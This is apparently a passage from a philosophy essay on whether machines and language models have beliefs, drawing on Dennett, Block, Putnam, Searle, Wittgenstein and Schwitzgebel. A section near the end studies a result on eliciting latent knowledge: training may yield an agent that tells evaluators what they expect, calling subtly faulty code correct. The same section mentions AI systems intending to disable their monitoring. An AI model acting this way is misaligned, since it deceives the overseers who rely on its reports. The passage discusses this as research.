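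*Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a sharper criterion, the "unity condition", under which intentionality is genuine only if it unites a range of behaviour that no single physical account unites. A thermostat set to 68 degrees may simply have a switch that closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. This physical account covers everything that an account in terms of goals and beliefs does, so we should reject the second as false. By the same condition, the robot M with its one-bit register has no beliefs either.

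The condition fits well with an example in *True Believers*. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and the Martians won't see what those ways have in common unless they think about what he wants. Nothing similar is true of the thermostat's switch. A chess computer seems to be like the stockbroker, at least if "a single physical account" means something shorter than its whole program.

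### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass any test of conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and the machine stores them. When somebody types a message, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

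A defender of Dennett can point out that nobody could build Block's machine. If the person typing makes only 20 remarks, with just 1,000 sensible choices for each, the machine would need to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses well must therefore do something cleverer than look up whole conversations, so good conversation remains excellent evidence of something more. But Block's point was about what belief and intelligence *are*. If the machine is conceivable and has no beliefs, then being predictable from the intentional stance can't be all there is to believing.

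Dennett could also say that the machine does have beliefs. The pattern in its replies is as good as the pattern in a person's, and describing it in terms of beliefs is far shorter than printing the table. This is consistent, but he wasn't always willing to accept such conclusions. Stich quotes him as conceding that we would withdraw our belief reports about some "people" if we found out that they were puppets under the remote control of Martians. Their behaviour would be just as predictable as before, so it must have been something about how they produced it that changed our minds. A modest repair would be to require that the system produce its behaviour by itself and in some general way, without requiring an inner sentence for each belief. The repaired theory could still count a chess computer as a believer, but we would have to look inside to be sure. (Searle's complaint is different. He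 would say that all these machines only behave *as if* they had beliefs.)

### When two interpretations fit equally well

The frog's beliefs were unclear because a frog does so little. But much more capable agents can also have rival interpretations. One example is a delivery robot that usually leaves with an umbrella.

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the robot thinks rain is | 20% | 50% |
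| Cost to it of getting wet | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella in the rain | 1 | 0.4 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella on a dry day | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected cost of going without | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of taking the umbrella | 1 | 1 |

The robot takes its umbrella on either interpretation. The two interpretations also give the same result for any other choice whose outcome depends on rain, provided that the second multiplies every loss in the rain by 0.4 and every loss on a dry day by 1.6. The robot's choices depend on probability multiplied by loss, and the second interpretation changes both without changing their product.

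Following the robot over time doesn't separate the two interpretations in the table. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) discusses the requirement that an interpretation stay consistent as new information arrives. If we treat a system as having certain degrees of belief now, we should be able to treat it as having the degrees of belief that the rules of probability give after it receives evidence. This excludes some interpretations. For example, if dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before a dry day, a robot's degree of belief in rain can't fall from 50% to 40% when it sees them. Both interpretations in the table meet this requirement. The robot's degree of belief in rain rises from 20% to about 43% on the first and from 50% to 75% on the second, and the two still agree about every choice.

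Dennett's rules give us some reason to prefer the first. If the robot has read a forecast of 20%, it ought to believe 20%, and it is hard to see why carrying an umbrella should bother it four times as much on a dry day. Where such considerations don't decide between two interpretations, Dennett accepts the indeterminacy. In *Real Patterns* he allows that two interpreters may see different patterns in one person's behaviour, and even make different predictions because each treats different actions as noise. There may be no deeper fact about which of them has found the person's real beliefs.

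Not everyone can live with this. The philosopher David Lewis held a related view, on which the right interpretation is the one that makes best sense of a person as a rational agent. In *The nature of representation interview* (2015), a philosopher who had worked on Lewis's version recalls concluding, ten years earlier, that indeterminacy would stop content from doing the work it needed to do, and that the extra constraints people had proposed didn't remove it. How serious this is depends on the question. It does not matter whether a frog believes in flies or in food if all we want to know is when it will snap. It matters a great deal whether a company's AI system thought an accident unlikely or thought it likely and didn't mind. Neither answer makes belief reports incoherent, but the second would make some of them less informative than we would like. (Putnam's doubts about whether any program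 could carry out interpretation in general are a separate matter.)

### Interpreting ChatGPT

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman restated this kind of view for language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which tests how well an inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers.

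Dennett told us to ascribe the beliefs and desires that a system *ought* to have, given its situation and purpose. Goldstein and Lederman's definition keeps the assumption of rationality but omits this rule. The omission matters for a chatbot, because it is so unclear what a chatbot ought to want. On their definition, if we can predict ChatGPT's answers well enough by supposing that it wants to help its users, then it does want to help them, whether or not it needs anything.

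The definition also applies to *particular* beliefs, while Dennett's main claim was about what makes something a believer at all. This causes a problem in the delivery robot example, where both interpretations predict the robot's actions sufficiently well. Read literally, the definition implies that the robot thinks rain is 20% likely and also that it thinks rain is 50% likely. Requiring the *best* interpretation would not help here, because the two predict equally well. It seems better to say that neither figure is definitely the robot's degree of belief.

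A language model gives us more evidence, because we can ask it how likely rain is. Its answer is only one more action to predict, and it might be misleading, but an interpretation has to fit the model's answers as well as its other actions.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to explain how a model can introduce a new name that refers to something. If the model has attitudes, its beliefs and intentions can make the name refer, as a person's would. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and doesn't presuppose that a system with beliefs is conscious or intelligent. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several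 theories of representation. Requiring internal representations would also help exclude Block's machine, which has all the right dispositions but only a lookup table inside.

When we ask what ChatGPT believes, it is unclear what we should be interpreting. "ChatGPT" might mean the trained network, one conversation with it, or a character it adopts. If Ann tells it in one conversation that she is allergic to nuts, we can predict its recipes there by saying that it believes she is allergic. The prediction will fail in a separate conversation with no record of what she said, although the same network writes the recipes in both. Dung and Thormann (2026), who study whether models that deceive people are only playing a role, leave open which of these things has the mental states. A predictive standard may give different answers for different beliefs. We can predict what the network will write in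 almost any conversation by saying that it believes Paris is the capital of France, while the belief about Ann's allergy seems to belong only to the conversation in which she mentioned it.

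## What non-computability shows about representation and belief

Dennett's method relies on an interpreter to judge what a system ought to believe and want. If no program could do the interpreter's job, we might suspect that there are no facts about what a system believes and wants, at least when the system is a machine. This worry is about computability, which is easy to confuse with truth-functionality because computers are closely associated with both.

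A type of question is *decidable* if some algorithm gives the right answer, yes or no, to every question of that type in finite time. The definition has to be about types, because any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable. One of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

### Four combinations

An expression can be truth-functional or not, and questions about its truth can be decidable or not. All four combinations occur.

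| | Decidable | Not decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-functional | "p and q" | "None of p₁, p₂, p₃ ... is true", for an endless series |
| Not truth-functional | "A knows that p", in a finite model | "A would eventually assent to p" |

A program that has the truth values of p and q can look up the truth value of "p and q" in a truth table. Knowledge in a finite model isn't truth-functional, but a program can determine whether an agent knows p by checking whether p is true in every state the agent can't rule out, as in the sender and receiver example.

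The top right cell is more surprising. In the *Tractatus*, a generalisation is a truth-function however many cases it covers, because the operation N can deny any number of propositions at once. Wittgenstein later gave up this treatment of infinitely many cases. Suppose a machine never wears out or runs out of memory, and let pₙ be "the machine stops in the nth minute". "The machine never stops" denies every pₙ, so their truth values fix its truth value. But if the machine runs forever, somebody who checks minute by minute will never finish checking.

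An argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no method can work out, for every program and input, whether the program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. If a program H could always do this, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong either way, so H can't exist.

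The bottom right cell follows in a few lines:

1. Take any program P. Build a machine that answers yes at once when we ask whether Paris is the capital of France. When we ask whether the Danube flows through Belgrade, it runs P first, and answers yes if P halts.
2. The machine would eventually assent to the sentence about the Danube if and only if P halts.
3. So an algorithm that could always tell what a machine would eventually assent to could also tell whether any program halts.
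4. No algorithm can do that.

If P never halts, the machine assents to one of these true sentences and not to the other, so "would eventually assent to" isn't truth-functional either. But this one pair of sentences is enough to show that, whereas the proof of undecidability needed a machine for every program P.

The proof rules out a method that works for every machine to determine whether it would output "yes". Each machine still either would or wouldn't, because P either halts or doesn't. If a machine would output "yes", we can find out by waiting, and we can sometimes prove that it wouldn't, for instance when P just adds 1 to a number over and over.

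A time limit removes the difficulty. We can find out whether a machine would assent within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Finite memory also removes the difficulty in principle. Suppose the machine has n bits of memory, makes no random choices and receives nothing from outside while it works. It has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it has taken 2ⁿ steps without answering, it has been in some state twice. It will then repeat itself forever and never answer. This is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has far more possible states than a computer taking a billion steps a second could have gone through since the Big Bang.

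We usually say that someone believes something only if they would assent to it fairly soon. We say Ann believes that Paris is larger than a teapot because she would agree straight away. If the robot in front of the safe would need a thousand years of calculation to find the prime factors, we wouldn't say that it already believes they are the combination. "Would eventually assent to" is therefore a poor definition of "believes", and the undecidability of what a machine would eventually assent to tells us little about belief.

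### Putnam's argument against his own theory

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are computational states of the brain, a view he called *functionalism*. Ian Hacking's review in the London Review of Books (1989) explains the idea with tax software. Different computers, or a clerk with a pencil, can do the same calculation through quite different physical events. In the same way, Putnam thought, creatures with different chemistry could share a belief by being in the same computational state.

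In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he turned this argument against functionalism itself. We can set out his case as follows:

1. Believers who share a belief can be in indefinitely many different computational states.
2. What makes their beliefs the same is that a reasonable interpretation gives them the same content.
3. No algorithm captures reasonable interpretation.
4. So we can't define what it is to have a given belief in computational terms.

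Itō, in *パットナムの機能主義批判* ("Putnam's Critique of Functionalism"), distinguishes two versions of functionalism that Putnam attacks. On the simpler version, everyone who believes that there is a cat on the mat is in the same physical or computational state. Premise 1 is aimed at this version. A Thai speaker with this belief would express it using the word "meew", and may have learned about cats differently and associate them with different things, so nothing guarantees that his brain and Ann's run matching programs.

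The other version allows people with the same belief to be in different states, as long as those states are equivalent under a relation we can define. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to rule this out. Suppose Ann grew up with tabbies and the Thai speaker with Siamese cats. They disagree about what a typical cat looks like, but we overlook the difference and translate "meew" as "cat". If he told us that every meew has feathers and lays eggs, we would change the translation. In cases between these two, an interpreter has to decide whether he has odd beliefs about cats or ordinary beliefs about something else. Putnam calls this a question of reasonableness, and Itō quotes his view that formalising such judgements would be about as hard as surveying the whole of human nature.

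A functionalist might reply that it could still be done in principle. After all, we could imagine a list of every physically possible situation in which somebody believes that there is a cat on the mat, joined together with "or". Putnam answers that an infinite list with no rule behind it wouldn't be a reduction. When physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, they could state the identity in a few words and use it to explain what temperature does. The list would explain nothing. (Lokhorst's definitions of belief in infinite worlds had the same fault.)

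Premise 3 seems the weakest. The enormous difficulty of a task doesn't show that no algorithm could do it. Ann can interpret a Thai speaker quite well without having surveyed human nature, and if her brain works like a finite machine, some program interprets people as well as she does. Putnam could say that Ann's judgement isn't the standard, since other people may correct her and she may come to agree with them. That is true, but it makes reasonable interpretation an ideal that no human fully meets either. He also argues, using Gödel's work on the limits of proof, that if some program did describe all our ways of reasoning, we could never use them to justify the claim that it was the right program. That would limit what we can know about such a program, but it wouldn't show that none exists.

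Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion is about definitions. According to *Representation and Reality [Book Review]* (1991), Putnam denies that mental states of one kind share a nature that science could specify, but allows that each individual state may depend on computational states. He writes, in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books, that mental states "may be emergent from and may be supervenient upon our computational states". He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein. It is hard to find one property that makes chess, ring-a-ring o' roses and gladiatorial combat all games, but "they are playing a game" is still often true.

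Putnam didn't think psychology had to wait for a definition either. In *Computational psychology and interpretation theory* (1983), he rejects a claim Zenon Pylyshyn made in conversation, that cognitive psychology is impossible without a well-defined notion of sameness of content. If Putnam was right, researchers could also study what machines believe without such a notion. His argument applies to brains as much as to computers, so it gives us no reason to say that Ann has beliefs and a machine can't.

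### Does a cup of tea compute?

Putnam also argues, in an appendix to his book, that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton (an abstract machine with finitely many states, like the Moore machine). Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that this threatens David Chalmers's thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. Together, the two claims imply that every ordinary physical system has a mind.

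We can see how the argument works by comparing the robot M's register with a cup of tea that somebody left in the room.

| Time | M's register | Temperature of the tea | Our label for the tea's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 1 | 80°C | 1 |
| 8:05 | 1 | 71°C | 1 |
| 8:10 | 0 | 63°C | 0 |

We let "state 1" mean being at 80 or 71 degrees, and "state 0" mean being at 63 degrees. The tea has then gone through the same states as the register. This works for any sequence of states, because the tea never returns to an earlier temperature and we can choose the labels afterwards. Putnam assumes that ordinary objects are constantly changing in a similar way. If being in state 1 were enough to believe that the door is open, the tea would have believed it until some time after 8:05.

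Putnam's theorem covers only automata without inputs and outputs, so it does not apply to M's register, which takes input from the sensor. For automata with inputs and outputs, he argued that anything with the right outward behaviour realises every automaton with that behaviour. The tea would not qualify, but internal differences between two robots that behave alike would no longer matter, so functionalism would become a form of behaviourism.

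Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper, "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?", that going through the right states once isn't enough to implement a program. The system must also be one that *would* have gone through the right states if things had been different. If M had looked at the door at 8:05, its register would have changed to 0, whereas the tea would have been at 71 degrees whether or not anybody looked at the door. Our labels describe what the tea did, but we can't use them to predict what else it might have done.

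He admitted that this condition isn't enough for automata with no inputs, because almost anything with a clock and a dial can satisfy it. So he added that the states of an interesting computer have parts. A machine with 8,000 bits needs 8,000 separate physical components, each of which affects the others as the program requires. A single temperature can't play all these roles, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the molecules in the tea did. *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* also finds a modal error in the theorem, a mistake about what is possible or necessary. Hensel and Miłkowski's *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* reviews a book that rejects all of Putnam's arguments against functionalism.

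Chalmers's reply leaves some uncertainty about what a thing computes. Take an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", and "or" if low voltage does. It meets Chalmers's conditions on both readings, but it is still far from computing everything, and what it is connected to may favour one reading.

Putnam's theorem is more threatening than the halting problem because it would affect the facts themselves. If every object ran every program, then which program a machine runs could hardly help determine what it believes. I think Chalmers's conditions remove most of this threat, since they let us say that M stores information about the door but the tea doesn't.

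### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. Let F be a formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose theorems a program could list. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true if and only if F doesn't prove it. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose argued that we can see that G is true, so no such system captures everything we can know.

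Gödel's theorem gives us only "if F is consistent, then G". To get G, we need the premise that F is consistent, and F is supposed to contain all our mathematical reasoning. The standard reply, which Putnam made, is that F can also prove "if F is consistent, then G". F can't prove its own consistency, but it isn't clear that we can either. Frege was confident in the axioms of his system until Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

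*A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* argues that Lucas and Penrose make a logical error, and that Putnam's own use of Gödel avoids it only by running into a paradox. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that mathematicians know something no machine could prove, a machine could still believe that Paris is the capital of France.

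### A log of everything a system thinks

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes trying to build a "thought logger", a program that lists an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. Its input would be a description of the system's algorithm and current state, and perhaps facts about its surroundings. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

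A complete log may be impossible because it would never end. If a system believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, at least in the sense that it would accept each of these if asked. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones, or letting people search for those they want to know about. Nobody could finish writing an endless list, but it is coherent to have endlessly many beliefs. For example, Ann believes that she is shorter than 10 metres, shorter than 11 metres, and so on.

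The halting problem might also prevent us from completing the log. Chalmers points out that, at least if we are algorithmic ourselves, we can't always know whether a system halts, and its attitudes may sometimes depend on that. Whether they do depends on what belief is. If a system believes whatever it would eventually conclude, we would have to know whether P halts in order to log our earlier machine's belief about the Danube. If it believes only what it is ready to answer within a second, the logger can run a copy for one second and record the result. So the halting problem would limit our knowledge of some attitudes, and rule out a logger that works for every possible system, but only on theories of belief that put no limit on how long the system may take.

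The logger also needs a theory of which attitudes go with which computational states and surroundings. Putnam thought we could never have one. Chalmers says a complete theory is neither obviously possible nor obviously impossible, and he expects that we can find partial theories for particular systems or attitudes. Researchers who study AI also have an advantage over those who study people, because they can know almost everything about the algorithm. Even a partial log could be very useful, since a safety team may care whether a system intends to disable its monitoring, but not whether it believes that either it intends this or 2 is odd.

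### Training a system to report its beliefs

We could train a machine to tell us its beliefs, rather than reading them from its workings ourselves. Researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that one broad way of doing this can't guarantee success.

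They distinguish honest answers from true ones. An answer is honest if it gives what the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. In one of their examples, a football referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. The linesmen correctly report that a goal was onside, but he doesn't believe them and rules it offside, so his decision is honest but wrong.

Developers usually can't see what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward answers that a human evaluator thinks are correct. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer who checks its answers. The table compares an honest agent that understands the code with one that predicts what the engineer will think.

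| Code | What the engineer thinks | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: no fault | correct | "correct" | "correct" |
| In training: obvious fault | faulty | "faulty" | "faulty" |
| After training: subtle fault | correct | "faulty" | "correct" |

Both agents get full marks in training, so nothing in their marks can tell the developers which one they have. The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that:

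- the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other situations;
- the training method is indifferent between agents that do as well as possible in training, so it might produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's judgments instead of answering honestly. The proof is that giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator require the same answers throughout training, and differ only where the evaluator is wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then, under some further technical conditions, *every* agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest.

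The theorem doesn't imply that training *will* produce a dishonest agent, and a method that favours honest agents for some other reason isn't indifferent in the required sense. Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence about a system's internal workings as feedback, which might provide such a reason. The obstacle is missing information rather than non-computability. Even unlimited computing time wouldn't let the developers tell from the marks alone whether an agent is honest, just as a teacher can't tell from marks alone whether a pupil believes an answer or has learned to write whatever the teacher thinks.

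Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. They point out that without shared variables, it may be hard even to define honesty, because a question might be about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. An interpreter would then have to decide what in the model comes closest, much as we had to decide whether "meew" means "cat".

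The result limits a training method and, if developers have nothing else to go on, what they can know, but there can still be facts about what the agent believes. Friedl and colleagues represent those beliefs as a causal model of the world, without claiming that the agent has a mind. But they need the agent to have such a model, because an agent that predicts the engineer's judgement is dishonest about the subtle fault only if its own model makes it most probable that the code is faulty.

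## Whether a machine is the right kind of subject

We can call an agent's answers honest or dishonest without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Some people think we should say no more than that, because a machine isn't the sort of thing that can believe. On this view, "this computer believes that Paris is the capital of France" is like "the number seven is asleep". "Is asleep" raises no puzzle about truth-functions or substitution, but numbers can't be asleep or awake. Philosophers call this a category mistake, a term Gilbert Ryle made popular in 1949. If the sentence about the computer is also a category mistake, it would still be one even if "believes" raised no more logical puzzles than "not" does.

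### Wittgenstein's later remarks

In *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein asks how people use words like "think" and what they accept as showing that somebody thinks something. He no longer looks for the hidden form of "A believes that p". At §281 he writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, that it sees, is deaf or is conscious. At §359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and whether we should call the human body such a machine. At §360 he considers the objection that a machine surely can't think, asks "Is that an empirical statement?" and answers that it isn't. He adds that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think, although we also say it of dolls and spirits.

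"Machines can't think" is a remark about how we use the word "think", not something discovered by examining machines. In the *Tractatus*, a belief report needed a subject complex enough to contain a picture of the situation, which excluded only a simple soul. On Wittgenstein's later view, finding such a picture wouldn't settle whether the subject believes anything. A child learns to say "Mum thinks it's raining" from what her mother says and does, such as reaching for an umbrella. Wittgenstein calls the things we go by in using a word its *criteria*. For the robot M, the question is whether it behaves enough like something that thinks the door is open, not whether the 1 in its register pictures an open door.

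§281 leaves open how much likeness to a human being is enough. On a strict reading, a believer has to share a good deal of human life, including getting hungry and getting hurt. The words in brackets suggest a more lenient reading. The remark is also about sensation and consciousness, and belief may require less likeness than these do, since we say that a bank thinks interest rates will fall but not that it has toothache.

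Wittgenstein also discusses a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. "It is raining, but Ann doesn't believe that it is" sounds fine. Wittgenstein's explanation is that we normally use "I believe it's raining" much as we use "it's raining", perhaps with less confidence, rather than to report something we have noticed about ourselves. He remarks that we can mistrust our own senses but not our own belief, and that a verb meaning "to believe falsely" would have no sensible use in the first-person present tense.

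A chatbot that states that Paris is the capital of France and then says it has no beliefs produces something very like Moore's sentence. We wouldn't know what to make of a person who did this. But a talking thermometer that announced "It is 20 degrees, and I have no beliefs" wouldn't puzzle anyone, because we don't take it to be vouching for the temperature. Whether the chatbot is more like the person or the thermometer depends on whether it asserts anything, and Frankish thinks it doesn't. The disclaimer can't settle this, since developers can train a model to produce it or leave it out.

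*Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality* applies Wittgenstein's later philosophy to GPT-4 by checking whether ChatGPT meets the criteria we use to attribute beliefs, desires and fears to people. When asked about its biggest fear, the standard version answered that it had no feelings. A version customised to act as a conscious AI said it wanted to understand human emotions, but a few questions later wrote, "I don't possess beliefs, desires, or consciousness in the human sense." The paper attributes this lapse to ethical restrictions imposed by the programmers, not to an inability to keep up the act.

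The paper's other criteria are harder to meet. When people act against a belief they have expressed, we expect an explanation, but GPT-4 lost track of things said earlier in a conversation and carried nothing over to the next. We also hold people responsible, but if ChatGPT writes something vile, we blame the programmers, much as we blame a small child's parents. The paper suggests asking when we start to blame teenagers instead of their parents, and answers that it is roughly when they have come to act on principles of their own. It concludes that the obstacles are technological and ethical, so our usage could change until it is natural to speak of an AI's beliefs.

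Whether a chatbot *claims* to have fears and beliefs seems the wrong thing to test, since an actor can claim fears he doesn't have and a stoical patient can deny fears he has. The point about memory is stronger, though OpenAI has since given ChatGPT a way to carry information between conversations. It is also unclear what a change in usage would show. We say that steamships sail, though they have no sails, because the word's meaning has widened. If the meaning of "believe" also widens, people who say in 2050 that computers believe things won't contradict someone who denied it in 1953.

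### Brains, engines and other parts

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used §281 to object to neuroscientists' habit of saying that the brain believes, infers or decides things. They called this the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It is Ann, not her brain, who believes that Paris is the capital of France, just as it is an aeroplane, not its engine, that flies. Their objection was conceptual rather than empirical. They thought that "her brain believes it" makes no sense, because nothing a brain does would count as behaving like a believer.

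Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that scientists have explained a lot by applying these words to those parts in a thinner sense. In his view, whether this usage makes sense depends on how well it works, and philosophers can't rule it out by consulting everyday speech. This is a reasonable defence of the thinner sense, but Bennett and Hacker could accept it and still insist that we mustn't go back to using the words in their everyday sense.

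Their charge is against attributing beliefs to parts, so it doesn't imply that no machine can believe anything. But it suggests that "the network's weights believe that Paris is the capital" may be wrong for the same reason as "Ann's left temporal lobe believes it". We know what the whole is when the machine is a robot, but we first have to identify it when the machine is a chatbot.

### Searle's lawn and Dennett's robot

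Searle's objection concerns where a state gets its meaning. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared three statements. Someone who truthfully says "I am thirsty" reports a state that is about drinking, however others interpret it, and Searle called its intentionality *intrinsic*. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figurative way of saying that the lawn is dry. It ascribes only *as-if* intentionality, which for Searle is no intentionality at all.

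On Searle's view, the symbols in a computer mean something only because people give them a meaning, and a computer has beliefs only in the sense that a dry lawn is thirsty. He thought that if we gave up the distinction between real mental states and figurative ones, we would have to credit everything with a mind, including water, which "tries" to get to the bottom of a hill by the easiest route.

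We are quick to see minds. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move about and described pursuit, fear and escape. They think that even the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can encourage us to treat ChatGPT as an agent, and that better conversational ability might only strengthen the illusion. This makes our impressions poor evidence of a mind, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong, since we also see pursuit when one dog really is chasing another.

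Dennett denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to guard your capsule. It has to find power and avoid dangers you can't foresee, so you make it able to form its own plans. Searle would have to call its goals derived, since it has them only because you wanted to survive. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, we are survival machines for our genes. If so, our intentionality derives from natural selection as the robot's derives from you, and having derived intentionality can't disqualify the robot without also disqualifying us.

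Searle can answer that natural selection doesn't want anything. "J'ai soif" gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, whereas genes don't mean anything by Ann. That seems right about the word "derived". But Dennett's example still shows that a state can originate outside a system and be the system's own. Searle then has to say what else makes Ann's thirst hers, and part of his answer was that a genuinely intentional state must be able, in principle, to become conscious.

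The distinction is also hard to apply to language models. A programmer decides that a certain number in a chess program stands for a rook, but nobody decided what the patterns inside a trained network stand for. The words a model produces have derived meaning because English speakers gave them meaning, but it is much less clear whose intentions could give the internal patterns derived meaning.

### Belief with an asterisk

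Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that what someone believes depends on how they are disposed to act, feel and think, not on their internal makeup. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them, and so on. An alien with those dispositions would have the belief too, even if its insides were completely different from ours. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in the brain makes a person an extravert, but being an extravert is just a matter of how one tends to act and react.

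In support, Schwitzgebel imagines that we keep "believe" for creatures built like us and say everybody else "schmelieves". Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan schmelieves it, but they act, feel and reason alike. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and we would use it for new acquaintances, whose insides we know nothing about. He thinks this is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

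His surface includes conscious experience, such as the feeling of revulsion, because we care about what our friends feel as well as what they do. A system with no experiences would therefore be at best an in-between case of a believer. For such systems he proposes "belief*", which requires only the outward dispositions and whatever internal dispositions we can define in terms of them. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

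- consistently says so when asked;
- often relies on it when it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- usually draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps all this up until it gets evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 were probably stable enough to have beliefs* about widely shared common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But they didn't meet the standard in general, because they changed their answers and contradicted themselves too often. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may not make this mistake, but we can still test them the same way. For a nursing robot, we can borrow an experiment from child psychology.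 If we secretly move the pills and the robot goes to the old drawer, it believes* that they are still there.

If we still require consciousness for belief, we can make the same predictions using belief*, but moving the pills is no longer enough to test whether "the robot believes the pills are in the drawer" is true. We would also need to know whether the robot is conscious, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. The requirement is that a believer would have certain experiences if she were awake and thought about the matter, since Ann believes things about Paris even when she is asleep.

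On the other hand, belief* requires little in one respect, since Block's lookup machine would seem to have plenty of beliefs*. Anyone who finds that absurd has to consider how the machine works internally, not just how it behaves, whatever they think about consciousness.

Chalmers similarly avoids the dispute by using what he calls *generalized* propositional attitudes. People argue about whether an AI system has beliefs and desires because those words seem to require a mind, but they are more willing to grant that it has models and goals. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

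### What "ChatGPT" refers to

All of this assumes we know which thing we are asking about. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan compared talk of a model's beliefs with saying "my phone thinks we're in the car park", though he didn't claim that no system built on a language model could ever deserve such descriptions. Some readers thought he meant that these systems can't have beliefs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan 2024) replies that his question, like the later Wittgenstein's, is when it is appropriate to use the word "belief".

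Shanahan's answer depends on the system. Strictly speaking, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. It does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger program, and Shanahan finds it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. A chatbot repeatedly samples from those probabilities and takes turns with a user, so it at least behaves. We can say that it "thinks" we wrote a certain paper, but it can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks that "belief" is used primarily in situations like checking the pot, where someone finds something out and acts differently as a result. The word fits better as we add cameras, web searches and finally a body.

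Many current systems can search the web and run programs, so by Shanahan's standard they call for less caution than a plain chatbot does. His example is also a demanding test if we apply it to each belief separately. Ann has never been to Belgrade, and if she came to believe that the Danube flows through it, she would probably have read that somewhere.

Shanahan compares kinds of system, but even within one chatbot, "it" might refer to several things. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss these candidates.

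| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the trained network, wherever it runs | behaves very differently in different conversations |
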